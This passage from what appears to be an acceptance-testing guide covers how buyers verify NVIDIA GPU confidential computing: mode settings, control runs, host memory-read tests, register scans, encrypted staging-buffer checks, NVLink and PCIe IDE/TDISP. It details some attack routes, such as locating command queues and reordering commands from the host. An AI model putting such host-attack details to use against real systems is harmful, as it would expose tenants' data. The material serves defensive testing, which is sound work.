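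A device certificate does not show which server the card belongs in or who ordered it, so a genuine card from another shipment would also pass a certificate check. A buyer who needs to rule out a swap can ask the supplier for a signed list of the device certificates in the delivery. If an accelerator has no device certificate, the buyer has to rely on the label, the reported serial number and the maker's confirmation.

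### Setting and confirming confidential mode

NVIDIA's GPUs have three basic settings: on, off and development, which NVIDIA calls "devtools". Hopper systems with eight GPUs use a separate setting called Protected PCIe.

| Setting | Effect | Use in acceptance tests |
|---|---|---|
| On | Isolation and encrypted transfers are active; the GPU blocks developer tools | Tests of the security claims |
| Off | Ordinary operation without these protections | Control runs |
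| Development | Transfers stay encrypted, but performance counters reopen and attestation fails | Finding faults in test programs; checking that the verifier refuses this mode |
| Protected PCIe (Hopper only) | One virtual machine gets all eight GPUs and the switches | Tests of eight-GPU Hopper systems |

An administrator changes the setting from the host with a tool that NVIDIA publishes, and the tool then resets the GPU. The tool can change one GPU or all of them. The administrator has to turn off confidential mode before turning on Protected PCIe, and vice versa. Protected PCIe must also be set on each switch. The setting survives restarts and power cycles, so a machine can arrive in whatever mode the factory or an earlier user left it. To return a GPU to ordinary operation, the administrator turns both modes off.

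According to Nertney's 2026 guide, the mode cannot be changed from a host with Secure Boot on. The NSA's acceptance test requires Secure Boot, so a buyer who follows both should check Secure Boot first, turn it off to set the accelerator's mode, then turn it on and check it again. Nertney also suggests changing the mode from inside the virtual machine, but states elsewhere that only a privileged call from the host can do this. The buyer should find out which is true of the delivered system, because if software in the virtual machine can switch the mode, an earlier attestation report may no longer describe the GPU's state.

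The tester can confirm the setting with the host tool, with a status command in the virtual machine and in the attestation report. The status command is easy to misread on an eight-GPU Hopper system. Nertney's sample output reads "CC State: OFF", but the next line, "Multi-GPU Mode: Protected PCIe", shows that protection is on. If the three sources disagree, the tester should rely on the attestation report, because only it carries the GPU's signature. In Kubernetes clusters, where software manages many machines together, NVIDIA lets operators change the mode on one machine or the whole cluster, so the tester should confirm it again just before each test.

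The driver also has to stay loaded during a test. When it exits, it destroys the keys it shares with the GPU, and the GPU can't start a new session until a function-level reset has erased its data. NVIDIA recommends "persistence mode", which keeps the driver loaded. Without it, a reset could erase a test marker before the tester searches for it, and the search would find nothing even if isolation had failed.

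### Why each test needs a control run

A control run matters in every test that passes when a search finds nothing, such as a search for a marker in the host's output or for plaintext on the link. A faulty search program or a crashed workload would give the same result. For the control run, the tester turns the protection off and keeps everything else the same. If the control also finds nothing, the original result is inconclusive.

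The GPU's confidential mode has to be fully off for this. Development mode is unsuitable because it keeps data on the link encrypted. The processor protects the virtual machine separately from the GPU, so the tester should turn off whichever protection is under test. Nertney's scripts for AMD servers can start a virtual machine without the processor's protection, but NVIDIA's confidential mode won't work with that setup because it requires a confidential virtual machine.

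The choice of control also depends on how the server assigns its GPUs to virtual machines. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* describes a set-up where each GPU can be assigned to its own confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's system for confidential containers requires all GPUs on a host to be in confidential mode and assigned to one virtual machine, so a tester cannot leave one GPU unprotected as a control and has to switch the mode of the whole server.

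Control runs also help explain failures. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list 11 sample programs that are expected to fail in confidential mode. If a program works only with the mode off, it may have hit a documented limit rather than a defect.

Firmware signature checks and attestation verifiers normally cannot be turned off, so the tester uses a valid input as the control, such as an unaltered firmware image or a fresh attestation report. If the system refuses the valid input too, its refusal of the altered one shows little about whether the check works.

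A control run exposes data to the host, so the tester should use random data and never real model weights. Afterwards the tester restores confidential mode and requests a new attestation report. The setting persists, so if the tester forgets to restore it, the machine could go into service unprotected.

### Fixing and recording the versions

NVIDIA's requirements change quickly. In February 2024, Nertney's guide required H100 firmware 96.00.5E or later. By August 2025 the minimum was release 1.8.0 (96.00.D9), although NVIDIA had accepted 1.7.0 for eight-GPU Hopper systems when it announced Protected PCIe. For the host, Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*, used a patched Linux 5.19 kernel on AMD servers, while the 2026 guide requires 6.14 or later.

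Test results can depend on the firmware and driver versions. According to NVIDIA's release notes, Hopper firmware 1.6.0 made a GPU or switch more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus during a power cycle, and version 1.7.0 fixed the problem. A tester using the older firmware could mistake this for broken hardware. The security firm CENSUS found instability in NVIDIA's driver, so a crash may reflect the driver version more than the chip.

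Versions can also change by accident. Nertney's 2026 instructions begin by updating every package on the host and later install the GPU driver without specifying a version. Since driver branch 590, the Ubuntu package names no longer include the branch number, so the same command could install a newer branch a month later. The tester should use the packages that lock the driver version, and should turn off automatic updates on both the host and the virtual machine.

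The test record should list:

- firmware for the accelerators, switches and management controller
- the server's BIOS version and settings, and the processor's security firmware
- the host and guest kernels, QEMU and the accelerator driver
- the attestation verifier and its settings

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* records exact versions and hardware details in a "validated configuration profile", which a buyer can use as a model. It also states that confidential computing features are free for research and proofs of concept but need a licence in production. Acceptance testing could fall into either category, so the buyer should ask which applies and file the answer with the record. If any listed version changes during testing, the tester should repeat the tests that depend on it.

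### What owners and cloud customers can test

Much of this work requires access to the host, which a cloud customer normally lacks.

| Check | Hardware owner | Cloud customer, from inside the virtual machine | What the customer must get from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical condition and serial numbers | Inspects the machine | Cannot test | Provider's inventory or an auditor's inspection |
| Platform certificate | Matches it to the server | Cannot test | Provider's record of the match |
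| Accelerator's identity and firmware version | Requests and checks an attestation report | Can do the same | Maker's reference values and revocation data |
| Confidential mode | Sets and confirms it | Can confirm it; normally cannot set it | Provider's procedure for changing it |
| Host access to protected memory | Attempts to read it as administrator | Cannot test | Results from the provider or a laboratory |
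| Encryption on the PCIe link | Reads the staging buffer or uses a bus analyser | Cannot test | Results from the provider or a laboratory |
| Data left after a reset | Writes data, resets the chip and searches | Can search newly assigned memory, but may not control the reset | Provider's reset procedure and test results |
| Refusal of old attestation reports | Replays one to the verifier | Can test its own verifier and key server | Test results for any verifier it does not run |
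| Refusal of altered firmware | Offers an altered image to the chip | Cannot test | Results from the maker or a laboratory |
| Control run with protection off | Switches the same machine | Can rent an unprotected machine, which is a weaker comparison | Provider's control results |

A customer who rents a whole server with administrator rights falls between the two columns. They may be able to attempt host attacks with the provider's permission, but they cannot inspect the hardware and may not be able to access the management controller.

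Test results from a provider or laboratory are useful only if they apply to the machine the customer receives. The customer should ask for the date, the accelerator model, the firmware and driver versions, the settings and the control results. It can then compare the model, versions and mode with the attestation report from its own machine. The accelerator's report does not cover the host's software or the management controller's firmware, so the customer still depends on the provider's statements or an outside audit for those.

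## Testing whether the host can read protected memory

The hard parts of testing isolation from the host are covering every route to the accelerator's memory and interpreting a search that finds nothing.

### How a host reaches the accelerator

At start-up, the host's firmware assigns each PCIe device one or more ranges of memory addresses and writes the start of each range into the device's base address registers (BARs). When the processor later reads an address in one of these ranges, the PCIe hardware forwards the request to the device. The device returns the contents of its own memory or of a register, a small storage location used to control the chip or read its state. Engineers usually call the address range itself a BAR.

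envytools' *PCI BARs and other means of accessing the GPU*, from an open-source project that documents NVIDIA GPUs, lists these windows. BAR0 leads to the control registers and covers at least 16 MB. BAR1 leads to the GPU's memory. BAR2 or BAR3, depending on the generation, leads to the area where the GPU keeps its own control structures. BAR5 is only 128 bytes wide, but it contains ports for reaching memory indirectly. The host can also read the card's configuration space, which identifies the card, and a ROM. Much of the list concerns old chips, so the tester needs the maker's addresses and sizes for the delivered model.

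*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the host can still access the windows after assigning the GPU to a virtual machine. With protection off, an administrator can read and change the GPU's registers and memory while a tenant's workload runs.

In confidential mode, a hardware filter in the GPU blocks most of this access. The part that covers the registers, which NVIDIA calls the "BAR0 decoupler", leaves a small set of them visible so that the host can still manage the card. The filter also blocks direct reads and writes to protected memory, which can make up about 90 per cent of the total. It blocks even the driver inside the confidential virtual machine, so it doesn't have to distinguish the tenant's requests from the host's. The driver has to use encrypted transfers instead.

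If the chip holds plaintext in its memory, only the filter keeps a host administrator from reading the weights. According to *CloakLM*, the memory is not encrypted because the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, and encryption would slow each read.

Other makers may put the barrier elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that the accelerator itself controls access in 26 of 34 designs for accelerators with separate hardware. Of the 17 designs for accelerators built into the same platform as the processor, 11 rely on the platform's firmware. Built-in accelerators often share the processor's memory, so the tester has to search ordinary host memory as well as any device windows.

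### The known-pattern test

The known-pattern test carries out the marker search from the acceptance criteria in eight steps.

1. Turn on confidential mode, start the confidential virtual machine and save a verified attestation report.
2. Inside the virtual machine, run a program that fills as much accelerator memory as it can obtain. Into each 4-kilobyte block it writes a random 16-byte marker followed by the block's number.
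3. Have the accelerator count the intact blocks, which confirms that the pattern is in its memory. Leave the program running.
4. On the host, read every documented window from start to end. Save each address with the value or error that came back.
5. Collect the output of the other documented routes, such as management tools, debug dumps and the management controller.
6. Copy everything to another computer and search it there. A search program on the host would hold the marker in its own memory, which could produce a false match in a memory dump.
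7. Count the blocks inside the virtual machine again and request a second attestation report. If the GPU reset during the search, the pattern may have been gone before the host looked for it.
8. Turn the GPU's protection off and repeat the test with a new marker, so that copies left over from the first run cannot cause confusion.

If the driver will not run an unprotected GPU inside a confidential virtual machine, the tester can use an ordinary virtual machine for the control run and record the difference.

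Small errors in the search program can hide a real leak. For example, a register read returns four bytes, so if the tester reads memory the same way, a 16-byte marker spans four reads. A program that saves those bytes in the wrong order will miss every copy of the marker. The tester finds the mistake when the program also misses the copies in the control run.

The block numbers show how much of the memory the search covered. Suppose the program fills 80 GB, which is about 21 million blocks, and the control run finds only 65,536 of them. The host has seen 65,536 × 4 kB = 256 MB, or about 0.3 per cent of the memory. An empty result with protection on would apply only to that share. The tester would have to ask the maker whether the window can show the rest, or report the result as partial.

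Memory encryption would make a scan that finds no marker harder to interpret. If the filter failed on a chip that decrypts data only for its own computing units, the host would receive ciphertext and the marker would never appear. This matters for Blackwell because sources disagree on whether it encrypts its memory. To check for this kind of failure, the tester can scan twice without changing anything, then have the workload overwrite its blocks and scan again. If values that were stable in the first two scans change after the overwrite, the host may be reading protected memory in encrypted form.

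When to search depends on the design. The Ascend prototype by Dhar and colleagues blocks the host's access only while it handles a task, so the tester has to search during the computation. On NVIDIA's GPUs the filter should stay active for the whole session, so the tester can search both when the workload is busy and when it is idle.

Some products cannot be tested this way. According to NVIDIA's *Releases* page for its GPU administration tools, the May 2026 version rejects attempts to turn on confidential mode on GB200 and GB300 systems, which combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processors, because those systems do not support it. Buyers who expect isolation from a Blackwell product should check that the specific system supports confidential mode before ordering.

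### What each combination of results means

| Search with protection on | Control run with protection off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marker absent | Marker found | Pass, for the routes and memory that the control run reached |
| Marker found | Marker found | Fail |
| Marker absent | Marker absent | Inconclusive; the search may not work |
| Marker found | Marker absent | Fail, and the control run also needs explaining |
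| Crash or incomplete output in either run | Any result | Inconclusive, unless the output already contains the marker |

If neither run finds the marker, a restriction other than confidential mode may have blocked the search. For example, NVIDIA's *Using MFT tools on Secured GPU Devices* explains that on systems with secured firmware, the company's firmware tools cannot access GPUs directly over PCIe and must go through the driver. A tester could mistake this restriction for the confidential-mode filter.

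Diagnostic reports can mislead in the same way, because a report without the marker may lack the data that could have contained it. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* warns that the ordinary report script leaves out internal register values and raw firmware diagnostics on Blackwell.

A tester can easily mistake a crash for a blocked read. *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes what happened when a user ran NVIDIA's host tool on an H100 in January 2024. The tool warned that some functions might not work in confidential mode and then stopped with a program error. The user was only asking for the GPU's settings, which the host should be able to read, so the crash isn't evidence of protection, even though the warning makes it look that way.

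If the marker turns up with protection on, the tester should first check where it was. A copy in the GPU's unprotected memory could mean software put data in the wrong place, while a copy in the protected region means the filter failed. The maker can identify the region from the saved address. In either case, the buyer should not accept the machine until the maker has explained the result, because the workload had asked for protected memory.

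The least likely result is that the host finds the marker only with protection on. Chance is not a plausible explanation. More likely, the output files were mislabelled or a mode setting never took effect, and the attestation reports from the two runs should help to show which happened. Even if the control run was faulty, the run with protection on still counts as a failure.

### The register scan on an H100

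Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested the register filter on an H100. To simulate an attack, their program read all of BAR0 once with confidential mode off and once with it on. BAR0 covers 16 MB (16,777,216 bytes), and the program read four bytes at a time, so each scan took 4,194,304 reads.

Gu and colleagues sorted the answers into non-zero values, zeros and error codes. They give percentages for most of these, but an exact count only for the values that remained visible. The other counts below are calculated from the percentages.

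| Answer | Protection off | Reads | Protection on | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | about 333,000 | 0.02% | 1,042 |
| Zero | 11.81% | about 495,000 | 99.78% | about 4,185,000 |
| Error code | 80.25% | about 3,366,000 | 0.19% | about 8,000 |

The 11.81 per cent is 100 minus 7.94 and 80.25. The shares with protection on add up to 99.99 per cent because of rounding. More precisely, 1,042 ÷ 4,194,304 is 0.025 per cent.

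The number of visible values fell by a factor of about 320. Of the roughly 333,000 locations that returned values in the first scan, at most 1,042 still did so in the second, and at most about 8,000 could have changed to error codes. At least 324,000, or 97 per cent, must therefore have changed to zero. Such a large change is strong evidence that the filter was active.

The filter also removed most of the error codes. With protection off, an attacker can roughly map the registers from the pattern of errors and values. Turning protection on makes nearly every location look the same.

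This uniformity is also a problem for the tester. As Gu and colleagues note, a zero could come from a protected register or from an address with no register behind it. It could also come from a register that the host can read but that happened to contain zero at that moment. An error counter, for example, may stay at zero until an error occurs. So a result of 99.78 per cent zeros does not mean that the filter protects 99.78 per cent of the registers.

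To help with the third possibility, the tester can scan once while the GPU is idle and several times during different workloads. The host can read any location that changes from zero to a nonzero value. A location that stays at zero in every scan remains ambiguous, and the tester can find out what it is only from the maker's documentation.

The scan also covered only registers, not the memory window, so it cannot replace the known-pattern test. Its results describe only one GPU model. NVIDIA's November 2025 tool release fixed how the tool waits for the BAR firewall on the Blackwell family that includes the RTX 6000, because the logic there differs from that of another Blackwell family. A buyer of a card from either family should run a new scan using the window size that the card reports, since BAR0 may be larger than 16 MB.

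### What to ask about the registers that stay visible

The 1,042 visible fields hold 1,042 × 4 = 4,168 bytes, far too few for a model's weights. Their size is a poor measure of the risk, though, because a few bytes can give access to a larger memory if they work as a port to it, as the ports on BAR5 do. A field might also reveal how busy the chip is, or let the host change a setting that matters for security.

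Gu and colleagues could not say what most of the fields do, because NVIDIA keeps the register specifications private and its open-source software refers to only a few of them. They called on NVIDIA to explain the fields and why managing the GPU requires them. A buyer can put more specific questions to the maker before signing:

- Which addresses should return values in confidential mode on this model and firmware version?
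- What does each field contain, and why does the host need it?
- Does the value depend on the tenant's data or on what the workload is doing?
- Can the host write to the field, and with what effect?
- Can the field give access to any other register or memory?

With the list of addresses, the buyer can require that a card passes the scan only if every non-zero value comes from an address on the list. Matching the total is not enough, because a card could show 1,042 fields and still expose the wrong ones. A firmware update may change the list, so the maker should supply a new one with each release.

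Some makers will refuse to disclose this information. The buyer can then scan several cards with the same firmware and look for differences, which would catch a card that differs from the rest but not a weakness they all share. The buyer can reasonably accept a signed statement from the maker that no visible field reveals tenant data or gives access to protected memory. The test record should show that this part of the claim relies on the maker's statement.

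### Attempts to write

A host that can't read protected memory might still be able to change it or misdirect the chip. Wang and colleagues describe attackers who use registers to point an accelerator to a false page table, the structure that translates a program's addresses into memory locations. Attackers might also start or stop a task early, or move data between the host and the accelerator without permission. The survey rates access control inside the accelerator as effective against reads by the host, but only partly effective against changes to registers. The scan by Gu and colleagues only tested reads, so it doesn't show whether the host could carry out these other attacks.

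To test writes to memory, the tester can reuse the numbered blocks. With protection off, the host writes a different pattern over a block it has already located, and the workload should report that block as damaged. With protection on, the host tries to write through the same window, and the chip passes if the workload finds every block intact. The workload has to make this check from inside the virtual machine, because if the host reads the location back and gets a zero, it still can't tell whether the write succeeded.

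Registers need more care, because an arbitrary write can hang the card or change its settings. The buyer should ask the maker for a few registers that are safe to test and whose values the driver can see from inside the virtual machine. The chip passes if the host's writes do not change those values. A hang is a failure only if the contract covers denial of service, but the tester should always record it.

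The chip must still accept some writes from the host. NVIDIA states that the host turns confidential mode on and off with commands over PCIe, and the host can also reset the GPU. A test that forbids all host writes to registers would therefore reject a sound product.

Switching modes is also a useful test. According to Gu and colleagues, a new mode setting takes effect only after the next reset. The tester can use the host tool to turn confidential mode off while the marked workload is running, then search for the marker again. The search should still not find it. After the reset, the old session should no longer work, and an attestation report should no longer show confidential mode as on. Checking whether the reset also erased the memory requires a separate test.

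### Access from other devices

Besides the host's processor, other GPUs can request the data over NVLink, and network cards and drives can often read memory over PCIe without going through the processor. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment* (2026), a guide for customers who rent its confidential GPU machines, describes a second firewall that stops other GPUs from reading a GPU's memory over NVLink.

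The right test depends on how the server divides its GPUs. Where each tenant has one GPU, the tester fills one tenant's GPU memory with the marker, then attacks from a second virtual machine using the ordinary functions for opening another GPU's memory. Every attempt should fail. As a control, the tester puts two GPUs in one unprotected virtual machine and confirms that the same functions work there.

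NVIDIA's operations guide states that programs cannot pass memory handles (references that let one program use another's memory) beyond the trusted boundary. A tester can also check this by creating a handle in the first virtual machine, giving it to the second and confirming that the second cannot use it.

This criterion would be wrong for GPUs within a single tenant's virtual machine. In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, for example, the eight GPUs have to exchange data. The tester should instead confirm that every GPU and switch belongs to the tenant's group and that nothing outside the group can connect to it.

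Shared Blackwell systems, such as the B300 server that Yin and Wang studied, need the most thorough two-tenant test because the host manages the switches that the tenants share. The owner should place tenants in neighbouring groups, try to reach one group's memory from the other, and try again after the host has changed the groups.

Yin and Wang left network connections between servers and direct transfers between GPUs and other devices for future work. A buyer who plans to use either should add a row to the criteria for each device involved, such as a network card or drive. In each test, the device requests the marked memory directly, and the marker must not appear in the data it receives. The filter on the GPU's windows should block this request as it blocks the processor's, but the buyer shouldn't assume so without a test.

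### Debugging interfaces

Debugging tools show what a chip is doing, so they are an obvious route to test. NVIDIA's operations guide says that in confidential mode, firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems, a program that records a GPU's activity. The tester runs the program with protection off, when it should work, and then with protection on, when it should fail. NVIDIA designed its development mode to let the tracing function of Nsight Systems run. If the program works in that mode but fails in full confidential mode, the cause is most likely the confidential mode and not a faulty installation.

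The host has its own growing set of debugging tools. Since October 2025, NVIDIA's administration tool has been able to download debug logs from the processor that boots first on Blackwell and later GPUs. The May 2026 version can also save debugging data from every GPU in one file. The tester should run each of these functions during the known-pattern test and search the output for the marker.

A marker search cannot find a leaked encryption key, because the tester does not normally know the key's value. The maker should therefore state in writing what the debug files can contain. The tester should also repeat the search through the management controller, because the attacker in Gu and colleagues' threat model may use the controller to query the GPU or change its settings.

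### What a cloud customer can check

Cloud customers normally lack access to the host, and they may also be unable to turn protection off for a control run. In *How can I change the CC mode of H100 NVL*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Moon (2025) describes trying to do so from inside an Azure virtual machine with an H100. NVIDIA's tool stopped with the error "Operation not permitted". Customers should want this refusal, since software inside the virtual machine should not be able to remove the protection unnoticed.

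Alibaba Cloud's guide states that the host can perform only limited operations on the GPU, such as resetting it, and cannot read protected memory. The customer then checks that the processor's protection is active, that the GPU reports confidential mode and that its attestation report matches the manufacturer's reference values. None of these checks involves trying to read the memory from the host.

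A customer with administrator rights may be able to scan the GPU's registers from inside the virtual machine, which reaches the card through the same windows. Unexpected values would be a good reason to question the provider. Zeros would be weaker evidence, because the hypervisor controls the virtual machine's access to those windows and could supply the zeros itself.

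## Testing data in transit and memory left behind

A running workload constantly moves weights and prompts into protected memory and answers out of it, while the processor and the accelerator exchange commands and signals. On NVIDIA's GPUs, neither can directly access the other's protected memory, so everything passes through memory shared with the host, where only encryption protects it.

### How the encrypted path works

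Gu and colleagues list 44 session keys on an H100. Of these, 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move bulk data. Each engine has separate application and kernel keys for each direction of transfer.

AES-GCM combines the key with an initialisation vector, a 96-bit number that must differ for every message under the same key. Both ends keep their own count and raise it by one after each message, so the same plaintext produces different ciphertext each time. The sender also attaches a tag computed from the ciphertext and the key. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the receiver recomputes the tag using its own count and rejects the message if the tags differ. Altered messages and old messages that the host resends both fail this check.

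### The staging-buffer test

1. A program in the confidential virtual machine creates a random 16-byte marker, fills a large block of private memory with copies of it, and sends the block to the accelerator and back in a loop. It must not write the marker to a disk, screen or network connection, because that traffic also crosses shared memory.
2. While the loop runs, the host saves every memory page that the virtual machine shares with it, several times.
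3. The tester searches the saved pages on another computer. The marker must not appear.
4. The tester also looks for repeated 16-byte blocks in the pages that change during the transfers. AES works on blocks of that size, so a careless use of the cipher would turn the repeated marker into repeated ciphertext.

A tester checking for unencrypted GPU traffic can easily search the wrong buffer. Linux has a general staging buffer for devices that cannot reach private memory, and can log each use of it. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that this log recorded only disk and network traffic, because NVIDIA's driver manages its own buffers for the GPU. A tester who searched the general buffer would therefore find no marker even if the GPU's traffic were unencrypted.

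The usual control run with protection off is weaker here than in the isolation test, because the accelerator in an ordinary virtual machine can fetch data straight from the machine's memory, so there may be no staging buffer to find. A better control keeps confidential mode on and sends a second marker over an unencrypted network connection. If the host finds that marker, the saved pages include shared memory.

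Next, the host flips single bits in the pages that change during the transfers, while the program checks every block that returns. The system passes if the program receives either correct data or an error, and fails if the program ever accepts wrong data. If thousands of changes have no effect, the host has probably altered memory that nothing reads, and the result is inconclusive. The tester then saves a piece of ciphertext and puts it back in place of a later one, which should also cause an error. A refused transfer may end the session or hang the driver, which is a failure only if the contract covers denial of service.

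### The six paths on an H100

Gu and colleagues traced what else crosses the shared memory and identified six paths. They assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and read the shared memory from the hypervisor.

| Path | What it carries | Protection they observed | What the host could still see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
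| Commands to the management processor | Driver's instructions and the chip's replies | Contents encrypted | Plaintext headers, queue positions and address table; can change the positions |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | Small pieces of driver data | Contents encrypted | Duration, which hints at size |
| Memory-fault reports | Errors such as access to freed memory | Contents encrypted | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
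| Unified memory | Commands for moving pages between processor and GPU automatically | Set-up commands signed; later commands and signals encrypted | Set-up commands, their queue and their completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands that erase freed memory | Commands signed | The commands; can change the completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs | Weights, user data, program code and launch settings | Could not determine | Could not determine |

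The command path leaked the most. Its queues hold 63 slots in each direction, and a table in shared memory lists their addresses. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can find it among billions of bytes by checking whether each memory page starts with that page's address. The headers then show which slots are active, and one field can reveal the type of command with high accuracy. By changing the queue positions, a host might make the chip repeat, skip or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity and do not report an attack that changed a workload's result.

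Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 transfers through the management processor (453 reads and 3,941 writes). Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of each request took up most of it, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. A host that monitors the command queue could therefore distinguish large transfers from small ones. They recommend that NVIDIA make these operations take constant time or add random delays.

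On the unified-memory and scrubbing paths, some commands are signed but not encrypted. The host can read them and might redirect the chip to a different list of commands, but the chip should reject any command without a valid signature. The completion signals for these commands are neither signed nor encrypted. The processor that sends them can decrypt but not encrypt, and Gu and colleagues could not find out why NVIDIA designed it that way.

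Model weights travel on the CUDA path, the only path Gu and colleagues could not assess. NVIDIA keeps the software on this path closed, so they could see which keys it fetched and when it called the encryption library, but not how it used the keys on each kind of data. They call their account of how weights and program code are protected "reasoned speculation". On the B200, Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB while 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the virtual machine. This suggests that the driver encrypts bulk transfers, but it is little evidence about smaller items such as launch settings. A buyer's own staging-buffer test is therefore most useful on this path, and the tester should place markers in the program's arguments and code as well as its data.

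Gu and colleagues tested driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15 and reported their findings to NVIDIA, so a buyer with a later driver should ask which of the leaks remain.

### Leaked content and leaked metadata in a contract

The H100 in this study would have failed a criterion that allows the host to see "only ciphertext", because its queue headers were in plaintext. The supplier could object that NVIDIA's stated goal is to protect application code and data, and a queue position is neither. A contract can avoid this dispute by setting separate criteria for content and metadata.

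| Finding | Example | Possible contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Host can read content | A marker, prompt or weight appears in shared memory | Failure; the buyer may reject the delivery |
| Host can change content unnoticed | The program accepts altered data without an error | Failure; the buyer may reject the delivery |
| Host can read metadata | Queue positions, command types or transfer sizes are visible | Pass if the maker listed the item for this version; otherwise the supplier explains or fixes it by an agreed date |
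| Host can change metadata | The host moves a queue position | Failure if the workload returns a wrong result without an error; otherwise record it |

The size of a transfer may show how long an answer is, and the timing of commands may show when a customer is busy. A buyer who considers this confidential will need stricter contract terms that name the signal and set a limit. For example, the contract could require that an observer cannot tell two agreed workloads apart more reliably than by guessing. A supplier may well refuse, since even NVIDIA's published design leaves such signals visible.

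Timing tests need an external clock. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA restricts the GPU's precise event timers in confidential mode to prevent timing leaks, and that one timing function can return negative values. A tester who relied on that function might report NVIDIA's deliberate restriction as a fault.

### Links between accelerators

On servers with several GPUs, data also travels over NVLink. According to NVIDIA, NVLink is untrusted in its standard security model, so a copy engine has to encrypt the data before it leaves one GPU and decrypt it at the next. Because this slows some workloads, the links are trusted in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode.

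In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a respondent confirms that an attacker with physical access could read the unencrypted traffic in this mode. The respondent adds that analysers for NVIDIA's private protocol are hard to obtain, and that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles make an attack expensive but would not stop a well-funded attacker. A buyer of an eight-GPU Hopper system should therefore physically protect the inside of the server.

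Blackwell has encryption hardware in the links themselves, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. An owner cannot inspect this traffic in the host's memory, as they would a staging buffer, because it never enters that memory. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on the B200 blocks multicast, a function that sends one GPU's data to several others through the switches. They also measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent in eight-GPU training, which they attribute entirely to encrypted communication. A tester can look for both effects as indirect signs of encryption, but they show only that the mode changed how the links work. Proof of encryption requires a signed statement from the maker or a test by a laboratory with the right equipment.

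The record should also include the settings that divide the links between tenants. NVIDIA's *Version 582.16(Windows)* driver notes introduce two such settings, a default multi-tenancy mode and a trusted mode. The buyer should ask what each isolates and repeat the two-tenant test after any change.

### IDE and TDISP

Two newer PCIe standards could replace the staging buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts traffic in the PCIe hardware at each end of the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a confidential virtual machine. According to the Linux kernel's *PCI/TSM* notes, TDISP builds on device authentication and IDE so that an assigned device can access the virtual machine's private memory directly.

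A trusted component on the processor side authenticates the device over SPDM, checks its measurements and sets up the link keys. The device's configuration is then locked, and the virtual machine decides whether to accept the evidence. If it does, the device enters a running state and may use private memory. The configuration must stay the same from then on. As a negative test, the owner can change a locked device setting from the host during a workload and confirm that the device leaves the running state and loses access to private memory.

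A buyer should confirm that the delivered system uses these standards. The processor and GPU must both support them, and any PCIe switch between the two must pass the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper describes the method as available with suitable parts on one page and as a future option on another. Gu and colleagues, citing the release notes for driver 590, found that Hopper and Blackwell still used only staging buffers. Linux added its first support in version 6.19, released in February 2026. The kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* describes link encryption for AMD processors but only a skeleton for TDISP. Xu was still submitting the matching link-encryption code for Intel processors for review in March 2026 (*PCI/TSM*).

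The IDE standard has also needed corrections. CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three flaws that could let an attacker who can craft traffic on the link make a receiver accept old or incorrect data. The notice lists AMD and Intel as affected, NVIDIA as not affected, and most other companies as unknown. A buyer with an unaffected GPU still needs corrected firmware for an affected processor at the other end of the link. CERT/CC warns that operating systems and applications may not detect these faults, so an ordinary workload test would probably miss them.

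### Conformance tools and what a buyer can see without a bus analyser

Conformance tools check whether a device follows a standard. A device can pass and still leak data through a flaw that the standard does not cover.

- DMTF's *SPDM Responder Validator* (2022) sends a device SPDM requests and checks its answers. It covers SPDM up to version 1.2.1, which is older than the current standard, and DMTF describes it as still under development.
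- Intel's *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility* tests whether a device works with Intel processors over SPDM, IDE and TDISP. Its IDE tests include loading keys, starting encryption and stopping it. The standards it lists end at PCIe 6.2, while the corrections that CERT/CC describes are due in versions 6.5 and 7.1.
- PCI-SIG, which maintains the PCIe standard, approves commercial equipment for compliance tests. SerialTek's *Latest Kodiak™ Platform Available for Compliance Workshops and Authorized Test Labs* (2026) announces approval for link and transaction tests under PCIe 6.0. A buyer who receives a compliance certificate should ask whether the tests included IDE.

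The open tools are not fully independent of the products they test. Developers can build both tools and NVIDIA's open-source driver with the same SPDM library, *libspdm*. If the library implements the standard incorrectly, the tools and the driver could have the same error. Few buyers will run these tools themselves, but buyers can ask the maker for the logs, including the tool version and a list of skipped tests.

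A PCIe bus analyser is expensive and takes skill to use. Without one, an owner can still inspect the staging buffer, and anyone with administrator rights inside the virtual machine can count encryption calls, as Asad and Grunseid did. Transfer speed also gives a rough hint. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s on the B200's encrypted path, because the driver used only one processor core per GPU for encryption. If a system with the same software transfers data much faster than that in confidential mode, the tester should find out why.

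On systems with IDE, Linux shows the state of the connection in status files. According to Williams, who wrote their documentation, the "connect" file names the security component that holds a secure session with the device and is empty if there is no session. The session may not include IDE, so a name in this file does not prove that the link is encrypted. According to the kernel documentation that Torvalds merged, another file has content only while the device is in one of three TDISP states (locked, running or in error), but it does not show which one. An owner who trusts their own test system can use these files. A cloud customer would have to trust the provider, because the files are on the provider's host.

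### Searching for leftover data

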